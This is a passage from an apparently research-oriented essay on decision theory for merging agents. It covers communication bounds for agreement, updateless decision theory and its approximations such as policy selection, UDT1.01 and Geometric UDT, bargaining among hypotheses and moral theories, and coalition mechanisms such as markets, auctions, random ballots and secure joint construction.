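The first term of the upper bound is the communication needed to build a common prior. Each of the N agents can narrow down the possible states at most D − 1 times, and on the order of N messages are enough for at least one agent to do so. Once the agents' beliefs are compatible with a common prior, they adopt one and continue by Aaronson's method, which accounts for the second term. For a broad class of methods that build a common prior in this way without letting any single bit change beliefs too sharply, the lower bound rises to MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)), where ν measures how far apart the agents' priors were.

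Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, but his general lower bound is polynomial. It grows in proportion to the number of objectives and the square of the number of agents. It grows exponentially only if the number of objectives does, for example if every state of a complex world needs its own objective. If each party to a merger contributes one utility function, there are as many objectives as agents and the bound grows with the cube of the number of parties. Doubling the parties then multiplies the bound by eight, which is an increase they can handle computationally.

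For agents with limited computing power, the figures are far worse. Nayebi considers two such agents with a common prior and one objective, who need only agree within ½ with probability ½. If they must also pass as perfect reasoners under a lenient test, his upper bound on the number of samples and calculations has about 19 trillion digits. This bound is for one procedure, and a better procedure may exist. He also proves a lower bound for methods that work by sampling. If two priors differ by ν, in some cases agents must draw at least about 1/ν samples before they start talking. That number can be exponential in D if the priors differ only over an extremely rare event. But such a small difference barely changes anyone's initial expectations on a scale from 0 to 1, so the lower bound matters mainly to agents who insist on getting rare cases right.

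Agents who want to act together may not need to agree on estimates. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) has them announce what they expect the best action to be. This doesn't reliably reduce communication, because the conversation can be arbitrarily long even when a different method would need only a few bits.

### Early promises and mutual prediction

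In most hard problems, an agent that thinks for longer gets closer to the right answer, but this is not true of Ngo's third proposal, which binds an agent to the promises of a version of itself that had reasoned less. Suppose Ada asks what such a version would have promised about watering her trees on three mornings. If the earlier Ada had time to compare only a hundred of the 16,384 policies, she would have promised to follow the best of whichever hundred came to mind, and the later Ada has no good reason to keep that promise.

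Imagining that the earlier version had unlimited time to think doesn't help, because it would then also know the digit of pi it was supposed to be unsure of. The earlier the version that supposedly made the commitment, the less it could have worked out.

A commitment also does nothing for Ada unless Ben can predict or verify it. A firm that spends a month computing a delivery round can hand the result to a driver, who doesn't have to repeat the work. If Ada spends a month choosing her policy, Ben has to predict the result himself, or she has to show it to him and prove that she will follow it. Parties in separate universes can't show each other anything, so each has to do the whole calculation. With twenty parties, each would have to predict the other nineteen, which makes 380 predictions. They could avoid most of this work if they reasoned alike, because each could then treat its own conclusion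 as a forecast of everyone else's.

Mutual prediction also has a storage problem. Aaronson imagines that Alice's and Bob's brains hold n bits each. Alice and Bob would each seem to need more than n bits to consider every state that both brains might be in. He leaves this unresolved, but notes that only a small part of each brain is likely to be relevant to the conversation, and that beliefs about beliefs about beliefs probably become simple after a few levels.

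In his fifth proposal, Ngo partly anticipates the difficulty of prediction by asking for a prior that is easy to reason about. But this condition is hard to reconcile with his remark about intractability. If the other parties can't work out what the ideal agent would do, they have no reason to cooperate with it, and the commitments no longer serve the purpose he introduced them for.

### Whether an ideal can be a standard without being a procedure

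A defender of Ngo's list could reply that nobody expects to run the ideal. Exact Bayesian inference is also infeasible in large problems, yet statisticians use it as a standard. They can compare an approximation with the exact answer in small problems and improve the approximation where the two differ. Nayebi similarly defends his perfectly rational agents as a best case. If they need a certain number of bits to agree, less capable agents need at least as many.

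This reply is correct but incomplete, because a limited agent must also be able to use the standard to judge which of two shortcuts is better. Aaronson's work on agreement includes a test that can do this. A referee with unlimited computing power sees the true state of the world and the whole conversation, and tries to tell whether the parties were perfect reasoners or limited ones imitating them. The imitation passes if, for every test the referee could apply, the probability of a given verdict differs between the two cases by no more than a small amount, such as 0.00001. One can therefore grade an imitation by how easily the referee detects it. But Aaronson claims only that passing is sufficient for an honest agreement. Parties might fail because of some harmless habit and still make excellent decisions.

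Ngo's first two versions provide a more direct test. Suppose one shortcut gives Ada and Ben 5 crates each, and another gives her 6.5 and him 4.5. Each would get 2 crates alone, so the products of their gains are 9 and 11.25, and the Nash solution favours the second. If they disagree about the weather, each can estimate their own prospects by simulating both shortcuts under their own beliefs. They can make this comparison without finding the ideal policy.

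The later versions are harder to use in this way, because moving partway towards the ideal can be worse than not moving. In the second orchard, Ada and Ben average 5 crates each instead of 3 if both switch from their own favourite to whatever suits the year. If only Ada switches, she gets 5 crates in apple years and none in plum years. Her average falls to 2.5, while Ben's rises to 5.5.

In the commitment race, the better shortcut depends on which shortcuts the other parties use, so Ada can't choose between insisting and yielding without estimating how likely Ben is to insist. Ngo's fifth version is supposed to supply such probabilities, but Ada can't use it to choose a rule until someone specifies its prior.

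## Approximating updateless choice

UDT 1.1 is impractical because an agent must compare whole policies, of which there are usually far too many, and judge them by its original prior, however much it has learned since. Some approximations aim to reduce the computation needed to choose a policy while keeping the choice updateless. Others let the prior change, so the agent can learn but is no longer fully updateless.

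### A short run that instructs a longer one

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Abram Demski divides the agent's reasoning into a short run and a long one. Both use a logical inductor, the algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims. If the long run has n stages, the short one has f(n), where f is a slow-growing function such as the logarithm. The method has four steps:

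1. Run the inductor for f(n) stages.
2. Use its rough beliefs to estimate the expected utility of each program on a list. Each program takes a set of beliefs as input and returns an action.
3. Pick the program with the highest estimate, or occasionally a random one, so that the agent learns how the others perform.
4. Run the inductor up to stage n, give the improved beliefs to the chosen program, and do what it returns.

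Suppose Omega asks about the millionth digit of pi. After the short run, the agent still doesn't know the digit and gives odd and even about 50% each. It therefore picks a program that pays the $10 if the digit is odd. When the long run shows that the digit is odd, the program pays anyway. Demski argues that an agent facing a long series of such problems will settle on paying, provided the digits are too hard for the short run to compute.

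The method can also handle a predictor with less computing power than the agent. Suppose Ben plants apples for Ada only if a quick calculation leads him to expect that she will plant plums for him. Ada has time to reproduce his calculation exactly. If she chooses after doing so, she treats his forecast as settled and plants apples. Ben would predict this from his calculation, so he plants nothing for her. If she instead fixes her policy after a short run, before she knows his forecast, she can see that a policy of planting plums will get her his apples. Her run has to be short enough for Ben to reproduce it.

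Policy selection needs only a short list of programs, but someone still has to choose f, and Demski, who calls the method a "dirty trick", gives no rule for choosing it. A slower-growing f lets the agent keep more deals because it knows less when it commits, but its beliefs are also cruder. If f is the base-2 logarithm, a run of a billion stages would follow a policy chosen after about 30. If f is the square root, the policy would be chosen after about 31,600 stages, when the agent might already know some of the facts it was supposed to ignore. Ngo's third proposal similarly doesn't specify how early a "logically earlier" self should be.

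Ngo suggested in a comment that an even shorter run could decide how to use the short one. Demski replied that it would be better to follow human intuitions about which facts to ignore, because an agent that ignores too much may give up control to beings that don't exist. Soto thought extra levels might help in particular cases, but that each one adds foolish early decisions as well as protection.

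Policy selection also appears to fail in the *Troll Bridge* problem. A troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as one of its random trials. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying put 5, and being blown up 0. The agent should cross whenever it isn't experimenting, but Demski argues that it won't. Suppose it could prove that crossing leads to 0. It would then cross only as a random trial, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to 0, crossing does lead to 0. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that crossing leads to 0, and it stays put. However slowly f grows, the short run eventually becomes long enough to find this proof. Demski had not checked the argument in detail, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted it.

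Most of the claimed successes also rest on informal arguments about the long run. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* leaves open whether the agent would want to keep its method, since it can't keep deliberating about its policy after picking one. Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) adds that UDT gives no tools for coordinating several agents, despite early hopes that it would.

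### Choosing actions almost separately

*UDT1.01*, a ten-part series by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, looks for situations in which an agent doesn't need to compare whole policies. Diffractor argues that no method can do much better than trying every policy unless we exclude some possible worlds. For any policy, we can imagine a world that rewards an agent for following it in every conceivable circumstance and punishes any deviation. An agent that has to allow for all such worlds can't rule out a policy without considering it.

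Diffractor therefore assumes that the probability of each observation is an *affine* function of the policy, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. If Ada becomes 10 percentage points more likely to plant plums in a dry year, the probability of what she sees next changes by the same amount whatever she would do in a wet year. Such worlds take far fewer numbers to describe. With two actions, two observations and ten rounds, a general world takes over 10^311 numbers, and an affine one takes about four million. That count still grows exponentially with the number of rounds, and 20 rounds would take over four trillion.

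If expected utility is affine too, the agent can choose its action in each situation separately, as it can when no predictor links its answers. But affine probabilities don't guarantee affine utilities. In Diffractor's *Surprise Game*, an agent can take a safe 0.5 points or fight a monster, which is worth 1 point if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The monster is prepared with probability p, which is also the probability that the agent fights. The agent's expected score is

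0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p².

The agent's expected score is highest at p = ¼, where it is 9/16 of a point. Each probability is linear in p but the expected score is not, so the best choice depends on what the agent would do anyway.

Diffractor's agent relies on the fact that any smooth curve is nearly straight on a small enough scale. It starts from a prediction of its own policy and works out whether taking an action slightly more often would raise its expected score. In the Surprise Game, fighting slightly more often would raise the score if p is below ¼, but not if p is above ¼. The agent could adjust its policy by small steps, or it could fight whenever it predicts p below ¼ and play safe otherwise. If it predicts itself well, the second method should keep p close to ¼, because acting on any other stable prediction would make that prediction false.

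The series doesn't prove that this works in general. Diffractor expects small improvements to lead to good policies when there are very many directions for improvement. But they can lead to a poor local optimum, as in the button example.

The same approximation helps to show when an early commitment should govern a later choice. An *influence measure* is how much an action in one situation affects the probabilities in another. Suppose the agent originally gave itself a 1-in-1,000 chance of reaching its present situation, and its action there changes the probability of a good first round by 3 percentage points. If the stakes are similar, the effect on the first round matters 30 times as much as the present, and the agent should act as though it were following an earlier commitment. If the chance of reaching this situation had been 20%, the present would matter more.

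Diffractor uses this comparison to define outgrowing foolish early commitments. Along any series of observations, the average ratio of influence to probability should fall towards zero, so that the agent obeys its initial self less and less often. This is a proposed standard, and a theorem might one day show that some agent meets it. If the affine formula always gives probabilities between 0 and 1, then the total influence is limited, and a condition close to the standard follows. Even so, an agent might go on obeying its initial self in histories that it originally thought very unlikely.

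According to *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, the full rule adds up an action's effects on the future, on the past and on other possible histories. It also corrects for the earlier self's expectation that its later self would make mistakes. Diffractor tried to turn UDT into an algorithm with provably good behaviour, and reports that the attempt did not quite succeed, though the outline of such an algorithm is visible.

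### Letting the prior change

Even an agent that could choose a policy with little computation would still depend on its original prior. In July 2023, Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and SMK proposed *open-minded updatelessness*. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a reference page, defines it as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. In the original version, the agent revises its prior when it becomes aware of a possibility it had overlooked or changes its mind about how to set priors, but not just because a coin has landed heads.

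Demski argues for more learning than this in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). Suppose Omega tosses a coin once, you lose, and Omega asks you for $100 every week forever. If you had won, Omega would have paid you $10,000 for each week in which you would have handed over the $100 after losing. UDT pays every time, because each week's choice has the same odds and stakes as the first. Demski suggests that by the hundredth week you may feel foolish for spending so much on a world that never existed.

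Critics saw no difference between this and a single large mugging that you pay for in instalments. Demski later granted that the example mainly persuades people who already share the intuition, and relied more on a different example.

Suppose your prior gives some probability to a world of lizards who reward agents for having updateful policies. If the reward is large enough, UDT refuses Omega's offer on Earth. In the original counterfactual mugging, for example, paying is worth $45 in advance, but a one-in-a-million chance of a billion-dollar reward from the lizards is worth $1,000, so UDT refuses to pay. An updateful agent can dismiss the lizards once it sees that it is on Earth, but an updateless agent keeps giving their world the same weight as before. A prior as broad as Solomonoff's includes countless worlds of this kind.

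One reply is that an updateful agent can have a similar problem if it believes in a god who rewards strange behaviour after death. Demski agrees, but thinks UDT is worse off because it has both problems. Another reply is that for every lizard world there may be an opposite one that punishes the same policy. Demski doubts the two would cancel exactly, though he concedes he overstated how often such worlds would determine an agent's behaviour.

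A principle that Demski calls *Eventual Learning* would remove the lizards. At time t, the agent follows the policy that is best according to the beliefs it would have had at an earlier time f(t), where f(t) increases without limit. If f(t) is always a year behind t, the agent pays Omega for a year after learning how the coin landed, then stops. But if Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent can go on paying forever, because its year-old beliefs never include the result of the latest toss.

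The drawback is that the agent may want to prevent its later selves from abandoning deals it still values. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had proved that UDT avoids self-modification either. The theorems by Demski and colleagues now partly fill that gap, but only under assumptions about how the agent trusts itself. Demski doesn't insist on Eventual Learning, and leaves open whether some rich prior would let ordinary UDT learn without it.

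The deeper argument is that the designers of an updateless agent don't know exactly which prior to give it. If they had narrowed the choice to two priors and the agent could later work out which was right, they would want it to use that discovery instead of compromising between the two forever. The same problem affects Ngo's fifth proposal, which needs a shared prior but doesn't specify one.

One commenter proposed being updateless about physical events but learning freely about mathematics. That would be simpler, but the agent would give up the deals about digits of pi.

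### Bargaining among hypotheses

Demski's 2024 essay also sketches a compromise in which different possibilities bargain over the policy. Suppose Omega will ask you for $100 five times, with all five requests depending on the same coin flip, and you start with $500 whichever way the coin landed. An ordinary UDT agent pays all five times, since each payment adds far more in one branch than it removes in the other. Demski's compromise instead maximizes the product of your final wealth in the two branches.

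| Times you pay | Wealth if the coin favoured you | Wealth if it didn't | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The product is highest if you pay twice, but this is a Nash bargain only if the disagreement point is $0 in each branch. If the disagreement point is the $500 you would have by refusing, you can never gain from a deal in the losing branch, so you shouldn't pay at all.

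*Geometric UDT* (2025) gives Demski's full proposal. The prior is divided into hypotheses, and each is treated as a party to a Nash bargain. The disagreement point is what each hypothesis would score if the agent followed an updateful policy π₀. The agent then chooses the policy π that maximises

the product, over every hypothesis h, of (E[U | h, π] − E[U | h, π₀]).

Each bracket is the amount by which the policy beats π₀ if h is true. A second version raises each bracket to the power P(h), the prior probability of h, so that more likely hypotheses count for more. For a merged agent, the sides of Critch's imaginary coin are hypotheses of this kind, since each combines one party's beliefs with that party's goals.

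Demski's motivating example is an AI system that has to learn whether humans value rainbows or puppies. Each possibility has a 50% probability, and the system can tell which is true within three seconds. A universe full of rainbows scores 100 if humans value rainbows, and a universe full of puppies scores 90 if they value puppies. Humans may care only about their own universe, or they may have what Demski calls *nosy* values, which cover both universes equally. In this table, the rainbow score comes first in each pair.

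| Policy | Scores if values are local | Average | Scores if values are nosy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 0, 90 | 45 | 0, 180 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 100, 0 | 50 | 200, 0 | 100 |
| Make what humans there don't value | 0, 0 | 0 | 100, 90 | 95 |
| Make what humans there value | 100, 90 | 95 | 100, 90 | 95 |

With local values, UDT makes whatever the humans value. With nosy values, it always makes rainbows, even after learning that humans value puppies. Nosy values aren't absurd, since someone who cares about what happens in an abstract mathematical world has them. Mathematics contains descriptions of worlds other than our own.

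Geometric UDT doesn't allow the all-rainbow policy. An updateful agent would give the humans what they value, so the disagreement point is 100 and 90, and the all-rainbow policy would leave the puppy hypothesis with nothing. There is also nothing to trade, because every extra rainbow reduces the puppy hypothesis's utility in the same proportion wherever the agent makes it.

The following variation, which is not Demski's, leaves room for trade. Suppose rainbows are easier to make in the puppy universe and puppies in the rainbow universe. Each hypothesis scores 60 if the agent devotes that hypothesis's own universe to it, and 120 if the agent devotes the other universe to it.

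| Policy | Rainbow score | Puppy score | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make what humans there value | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Swap the two | 120 | 120 | 3,600 |
| Always make rainbows | 180 | 0 | Ruled out |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | Ruled out |

An updateful agent gets 60 whichever hypothesis is true, and Geometric UDT gets 120 by swapping. This is Ngo's paperclip and staple trade, except that two hypotheses about one agent's values replace the two kinds of agent.

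Ordinary UDT would also swap if the hypotheses were equally likely. But if the rainbow hypothesis had 90% probability, UDT would make only rainbows, for an average of 162. The weighted version of Geometric UDT fills the puppy universe with rainbows and gives 35% of the rainbow universe to rainbows and 65% to puppies. The rainbow hypothesis then scores 141. The puppy hypothesis scores 78, which is still more than the 60 it would have got from an updateful agent.

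Because the result is Pareto-optimal, it also maximises expected utility under some prior. Demski calls this the "fair" prior, as distinct from the "honest" prior the agent started with. Here the probability of rainbows is two thirds under the fair prior, instead of 90%. Several policies tie under the fair prior, as in the flat stretches of the first orchard, so the bargain is needed to choose between them.

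Geometric UDT changes which policy is ideal, but it doesn't make that policy easier to compute. With one hypothesis, the product has a single term, and subtracting a constant from it doesn't change which policy is best, so Geometric UDT becomes UDT 1.1. A method that always found Geometric UDT's policies would therefore also solve the max-cut and tiling problems. It would also have to calculate the updateful policy's score under every hypothesis.

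### Where the bargain breaks down

Suppose we add two hypotheses to the swapping example, one on which snow is good and one on which it is equally bad. Swapping rainbows and puppies doesn't affect snow, so neither new hypothesis gains. The product becomes 60 × 60 × 0 × 0 = 0, and the formula no longer favours the swap, a flaw Demski acknowledges. In this case the agent could leave out hypotheses that can't gain, provided it didn't make them worse off. But if the prior is so broad that every utility function has an exact opposite, any gain for one hypothesis is a loss for another, so no improvements exist. Demski says this will be common with machine learning, and suggests bargaining only within a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes human values.

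Lizard worlds create a similar problem. If the lizard world is a separate hypothesis, the updateful policy already earns the lizards' full reward. Any deal with Omega would lower that hypothesis's score, and a Nash bargain can't leave a party below the disagreement point. A lizard world could therefore veto every such deal, however improbable that world is. Demski hoped in 2024 that bargaining would limit the demands of lizard worlds, but it seems not to when the updateful policy is the disagreement point, so a winning coalition would have to exclude them.

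A commenter noticed a simpler fault in the formula. Two losses multiply to a positive number, so leaving both universes empty in the swapping example would give (−60) × (−60) = 3,600, the same product as swapping. The agent can avoid this by ruling out options that involve a loss before it multiplies.

The most basic objection, from a commenter, is that UDT was right to make only rainbows. If both hypotheses care equally about every universe, it doesn't matter which universe the agent is in, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agrees if "50% rainbows, 50% puppies" describes what people actually want. But if it describes their ignorance of their true values, making only rainbows risks a catastrophe that the agent could have avoided. The commenter replied that the nosy hypotheses already account for this ignorance. Demski answers that people should prefer Geometric UDT because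 it is better by their true values, whatever those are.

That answer works against an updateful agent, which Geometric UDT never does worse than, but not against ordinary UDT. In Demski's second table, UDT scores 200 and Geometric UDT scores 100 if rainbows are right. If puppies are right, UDT scores 0 and Geometric UDT scores 90. Choosing Geometric UDT means giving up some expected value to avoid scoring 0 if one hypothesis is true. That is reasonable for people who are cautious about their own values, but it doesn't follow from expected utility alone.

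The result also depends on how the prior is divided into hypotheses. If we split the rainbow hypothesis in the swapping example into three identical copies, the outcome under the unweighted product changes from 120 each to 127.5 for rainbows and 105 for puppies. The weighted version isn't affected, because the copies share the original probability. But weights don't help when the parts differ. In ordinary counterfactual mugging, a single hypothesis that covers both results of the toss gains $45 from paying, so the agent pays. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, the heads hypothesis can only lose from paying, so the agent refuses. The division determines what the agent is updateless about, much as f does in policy selection, and Demski gives no general rule for choosing it.

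### One bargain or many

Philosophers have studied a similar bargain among moral theories. Someone unsure which theory is right could maximise *expected choiceworthiness*, the average of the theories' scores weighted by each theory's credibility. This requires a common scale for the scores. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) examines an alternative that needs no common scale. It treats the theories as parties to a Nash bargain and raises each theory's gain to the power of its credibility, as in the weighted version of Geometric UDT.

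Nothing actually happens if moral theories fail to agree, so the disagreement point has to be stipulated. Options include the worst available score for each theory, a lottery that puts one theory in charge, doing nothing, and Demski's updateful policy. The Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* gives each theory a share of the person's resources in proportion to its credibility, which the theory's representative could spend if there were no deal.

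The size of the bargain also matters. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to local homeless people or to efforts to reduce the risk of human extinction. She gives equal credence to two theories, which score her options as follows, with the utilitarian theory's score first.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
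|---|---|---|
| Fund work on extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Fund homeless support | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny bargains over each decision separately, with the worst outcomes as the disagreement point, she should toss a fair coin for each. The expected score is then 0 on both theories. If she bargains over both decisions at once, she lets two die and funds work on extinction risk. This scores 9 on each theory, because she follows each theory on the decision that matters more under it.

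Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against the Nash approach. Nobody can bargain over every decision in a lifetime at once, and there is no natural way to choose a smaller set. Ada and Ben had the same difficulty in the second orchard, where they could get the gains only from a deal covering every kind of year. An updateless policy is the largest bargain of this kind, which is why it includes so many trades and takes so much computation to find.

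Another criticism of the Nash approach, which also applies to Geometric UDT, is that it is risk-averse about which theory is right but not about ordinary chance. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, a donor splits a budget between poverty and animal welfare because he can't decide between two theories. Under the Nash approach, it would be just as good for him to toss a suitably weighted coin and give one cause everything. In Demski's nosy example, a coin toss between all rainbows and all puppies has expected scores of 100 and 90, the same as giving humans what they value. Geometric UDT therefore ranks these policies equally, although the coin toss has a 50% chance of producing the catastrophe that Demski wanted to prevent.

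Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that at least one way of maximising expected choiceworthiness was better than bargaining. Bargaining seemed somewhat more resistant to domination by improbable theories with enormous stakes, but not immune. By the time they published the paper in 2024, they regarded the comparison as an open question.

Jenny's case also suggests a procedure that needs less computation. If a single bargain over both decisions gives the two theories equal weight, she can apply those weights to each decision separately and reach the same result. Letting two die beats killing one by a total of 18 points, and reducing extinction risk beats supporting the homeless by the same margin. A merged agent could similarly make one rough bargain over a sample of its future decisions and keep the weights. This works only if the decisions are separable. If Omega bases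 its offer in one decision on what the agent would do in another, the agent has to consider them together.

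## Keeping the merged agents separate: markets, auctions, votes and haggling

A merged agent has to combine everyone's beliefs and goals in one calculation. Ada and Ben could avoid that calculation by staying separate and agreeing only on how to make decisions. They might take turns, vote, or bid for each field. The result will often fall short of the Pareto frontier, but neither has to find the plan that is best for both.

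### Agreeing on a procedure

In Ngo's version of this idea, which he calls *coalitional agency*, an agent's goals are subagents that look after their own interests and bargain with one another. People, companies and federations of states are all coalitions of this kind. In March 2025, he asked what a group of expected-utility maximisers would build if they formed a coalition, and compared four answers.

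| What the parties agree on | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A full policy | Pareto-optimal | No help with problems the parties didn't foresee |
| A weighted sum of utilities | Satisfies the axioms of expected utility | Inflexible, and gives no method for building the agent |
| A decision procedure | Flexible, and the parties can build it | The parties may gain by manipulating it |
| A procedure under which honesty pays | Flexible, buildable and stable | Hard to design and to reason about |

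Ngo prefers the last of these. Bargaining over outcomes means deciding in advance what to do in every situation, which he considers deeply intractable. A procedure also covers problems nobody thought of while bargaining. The parties also can't usually see each other's utility functions, so they have to ask, and the answers may be lies. Economists call a procedure *incentive-compatible* if each party does best by being honest.

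Ngo's main example is sharing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose. If Ada cuts, she can guarantee herself what she considers half the cake without knowing anything about Ben.

An equal cut isn't always her best move, though. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half is vanilla, and Ada likes both equally while Ben eats only chocolate. If Ada knows this, she can cut off slightly more than half of the chocolate. Ben takes that piece, and she keeps nearly three quarters of the cake. If she doesn't know, she may cut across both flavours, so that each piece is half chocolate. Ben then gets only half the chocolate, when he could have had all of it without leaving her worse off. The rule needs very little trust or computation, but it isn't fully incentive-compatible and can miss the frontier.

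### A market for beliefs

Ngo suggests different mechanisms for beliefs, actions and values. Averaging is a simple way to combine beliefs, but people can shift the result by exaggerating. If Ada puts the chance of a wet summer at 60% and Ben puts it at 40%, the average is 50%, but Ada can raise it to 60% by reporting 80%.

In a *prediction market*, Ada would have to back that claim with money. Suppose a contract pays £1 if the summer is wet. To push the price up to 80p, she must keep buying contracts she thinks are worth only 60p.

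A market can also reproduce Critch's shifting weights. Suppose Ada and Ben start with £100 each and divide all of it between wet and dry contracts in proportion to their beliefs, which maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth. Both contracts cost 50p. Ada spends £60 on 120 wet contracts and £40 on 80 dry ones, and Ben does the reverse. After a wet summer, she has £120 and he has £80. The ratio of her wealth to his has risen from 1 to 1.5, and Critch's formula would multiply the ratio of their weights by the same factor. The match is exact only for traders who bet in this way. Ngo takes Critch's theorem as evidence that bargaining over procedures leads by default to some kind of prediction market.

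A market on one question takes little computation. But 20 yes-or-no questions have about a million combinations of answers, and keeping all their prices consistent is intractable in general. Traders can do some of this work, because anyone who spots an inconsistency can profit by correcting it. Logical induction uses a market of this kind, but the known algorithm is far too slow to be practical.

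A trader also gains from dishonesty if she cares enough about the decision that depends on the price. If Ada expects to lose £2 by pushing the price up, but the higher price would lead the group to plant a variety worth £5 more to her, she will push it up.

### An auction for actions

A trader can profit by predicting any single part of a plan, but carrying out the plan requires control of every part at once. Half of Ada's planting scheme combined with half of Ben's may be worse than either. Ngo therefore proposes an auction in which subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan. The winner pays its bid and receives whatever reward the plan earns. He borrows the idea from a theory of agents with limited computing power by Abram Demski and others.

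Suppose Ada's plan for a shared field will earn £800 and Ben's will earn £600. If the group simply chose the plan with the highest claimed value, both would exaggerate. In the auction, Ada loses £200 if she wins with a bid of £1,000. (A commenter pointed out that she might still overbid to mislead the others and profit later.)

She also has a reason to bid too little, because £601 would be enough to win. If she guesses too low about Ben's bid, though, the worse plan can win. One remedy is to charge the winner the second-highest bid. Ada then pays £600 whether she bids £700 or £800, so in a single auction she can't do better than bidding her true value.

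With one field, the auctioneer only has to find the highest bids. If there are 20 fields and the bidders care which combination they get, there are over a million possible bundles, and finding the allocation with the highest total bid is NP-hard. An auction also needs a currency that everyone values, and a party that has run out of money can't carry out even a good plan.

### A vote for values

A market needs a later event to settle its bets, and no event will show that Ada was right to prefer apples. For values, Ngo follows the philosophers Toby Newberry and Toby Ord in suggesting a *random ballot*, in which each option wins with a probability equal to the share of votes it receives. The randomness avoids Arrow's theorem, under which no deterministic way of combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions.

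In the first orchard, Ada can vote for apples everywhere and Ben for plums everywhere. Each then has an even chance of getting 8 crates or none, an average of 4. They could instead both vote for the compromise, which gives them 6 crates each. This table lists Ada's expected crates first.

| | Ben votes for the compromise | Ben votes for plums |
|---|---|---|
| Ada votes for the compromise | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
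| Ada votes for apples | 7, 3 | 4, 4 |

Ada gets one more crate by voting for apples, whatever Ben does, and Ben likewise gets one more by voting for plums. The random ballot therefore rewards them for voting honestly, but they each lose 2 crates when both do so. Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s that this loss is hard to avoid. If voters can rank three or more options in any order, a random ballot with fixed odds is the only kind of rule that always rewards honesty and never picks an option that everyone likes less than some other.

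Ngo expects the voters to recover the loss by making deals. Two subagents agree to switch their votes to a compromise, then bargain as a pair with others, which eventually produces a hierarchy of coalitions. But the table shows that each side would gain by breaking such a deal, so the deals have to be binding. Ngo also concedes that bargaining over votes encourages subagents to start from extreme positions to win more concessions.

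Drawing a ballot takes almost no computation, but each voter must first work out which option it likes best. If the options are whole policies, that means solving the full planning problem again. The vote saves computation only if the options are simpler, such as goals for this year.

### Whether a coalition would last

Ngo conjectures that expected-utility maximisers who bargained over procedures would in many cases converge on something like this combination of mechanisms. Market prices would then serve as the coalition's beliefs, and vote results as its goals. He calls all of this vague and tentative. One project Ngo has supervised treats a person's past, present and future selves as players in a game where their interests only partly coincide. Another extends results on cooperation through Löb's theorem to agents that reason with probabilities.

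A coalition also has to keep its agreements without an outside enforcer. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo asks why a later self should honour the promises of a badly mistaken earlier self. He tentatively answers that someone who breaks their past self's promises has no reason to expect their future self to keep theirs, so loyalty to oneself might become a Schelling point. This doesn't settle which mistakes are bad enough to justify breaking a promise. His example is a medieval believer whose main goal is to get to heaven and who later concludes that heaven doesn't exist. Keeping the goal unchanged would mean acting on ever more convoluted hypotheticals in which heaven existed.

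Another danger is what the economist Robin Hanson calls *organisational rot*, in which the boundaries between an organisation's parts break down and it works less and less well. Coalitional agency is prone to this because many subagents influence each decision. Ngo suggests giving each subagent clearly defined responsibilities, or reorganising them from time to time, but subagents may not trust a reorganisation imposed from above.

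One critic, responding to a talk by Ngo, argued that a successful coalition would stop being a coalition. The Portuguese man o' war, for example, is a colony of small, specialised organisms so well integrated that people mistake it for a single animal, a jellyfish. The critic suggested that bargaining subagents might pick a leader at random, which would turn the coalition into an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

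Ngo replied that choosing a leader at random is very far from the Pareto frontier. This is true in the first orchard, where it gives each grower an average of 4 crates instead of 6. But if Ada and Ben were sharing a plain cake and cared only about their expected share, a random leader would be as good for them as an even split. Ngo agreed that agents would look like unified maximisers in the limit of optimality, but he thinks that limit is so remote that the coalitional picture will better describe even significantly superhuman agents.

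### Which mergers the parties can build

The parties could avoid the losses from staying separate if they could build a merged agent on the frontier. When a commenter argued that two AI systems would always prefer such a merger, Ngo replied with the example of a marriage. If you and your spouse each make some decisions, and you can't always talk first, some of your actions will be inconsistent with each other. You could do better if one of you decided everything while taking both sets of interests into account. But the other would object, because someone with complete control no longer has a reason to consider anyone else's interests. Countries likewise put up with the inefficiencies of democratic competition.

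Ngo is therefore interested in mergers that the parties can build by calling on the existing agents, for example by asking one to make a proposal and another to accept or reject it. He thinks rationality in this setting can't simply mean Pareto optimality.

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, offered a way to avoid handing control to either party. In *secure joint construction*, an idea he credits originally to Tim Freeman, the parties proceed as follows:

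1. They agree on a program for a new machine.
2. They build the machine together, each checking that it really will run that program.
3. They shut down and transfer all their resources to the machine.

A party might fear that it will transfer its resources and the other won't. Dai's answer is to program the machine so that, if Ben's land never arrives, it does with Ada's land exactly what she would have done. She then loses nothing by going first.

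In an earlier forum discussion, Dai and two others worked out what such a machine could enforce in a two-player game. Each player submits a joint plan, which may involve randomising, and a fallback strategy. If the plans match, the machine carries them out; otherwise, it uses the fallbacks. The players can enforce any plan that gives each of them at least their *security level*, the most they can guarantee themselves whatever the other does.

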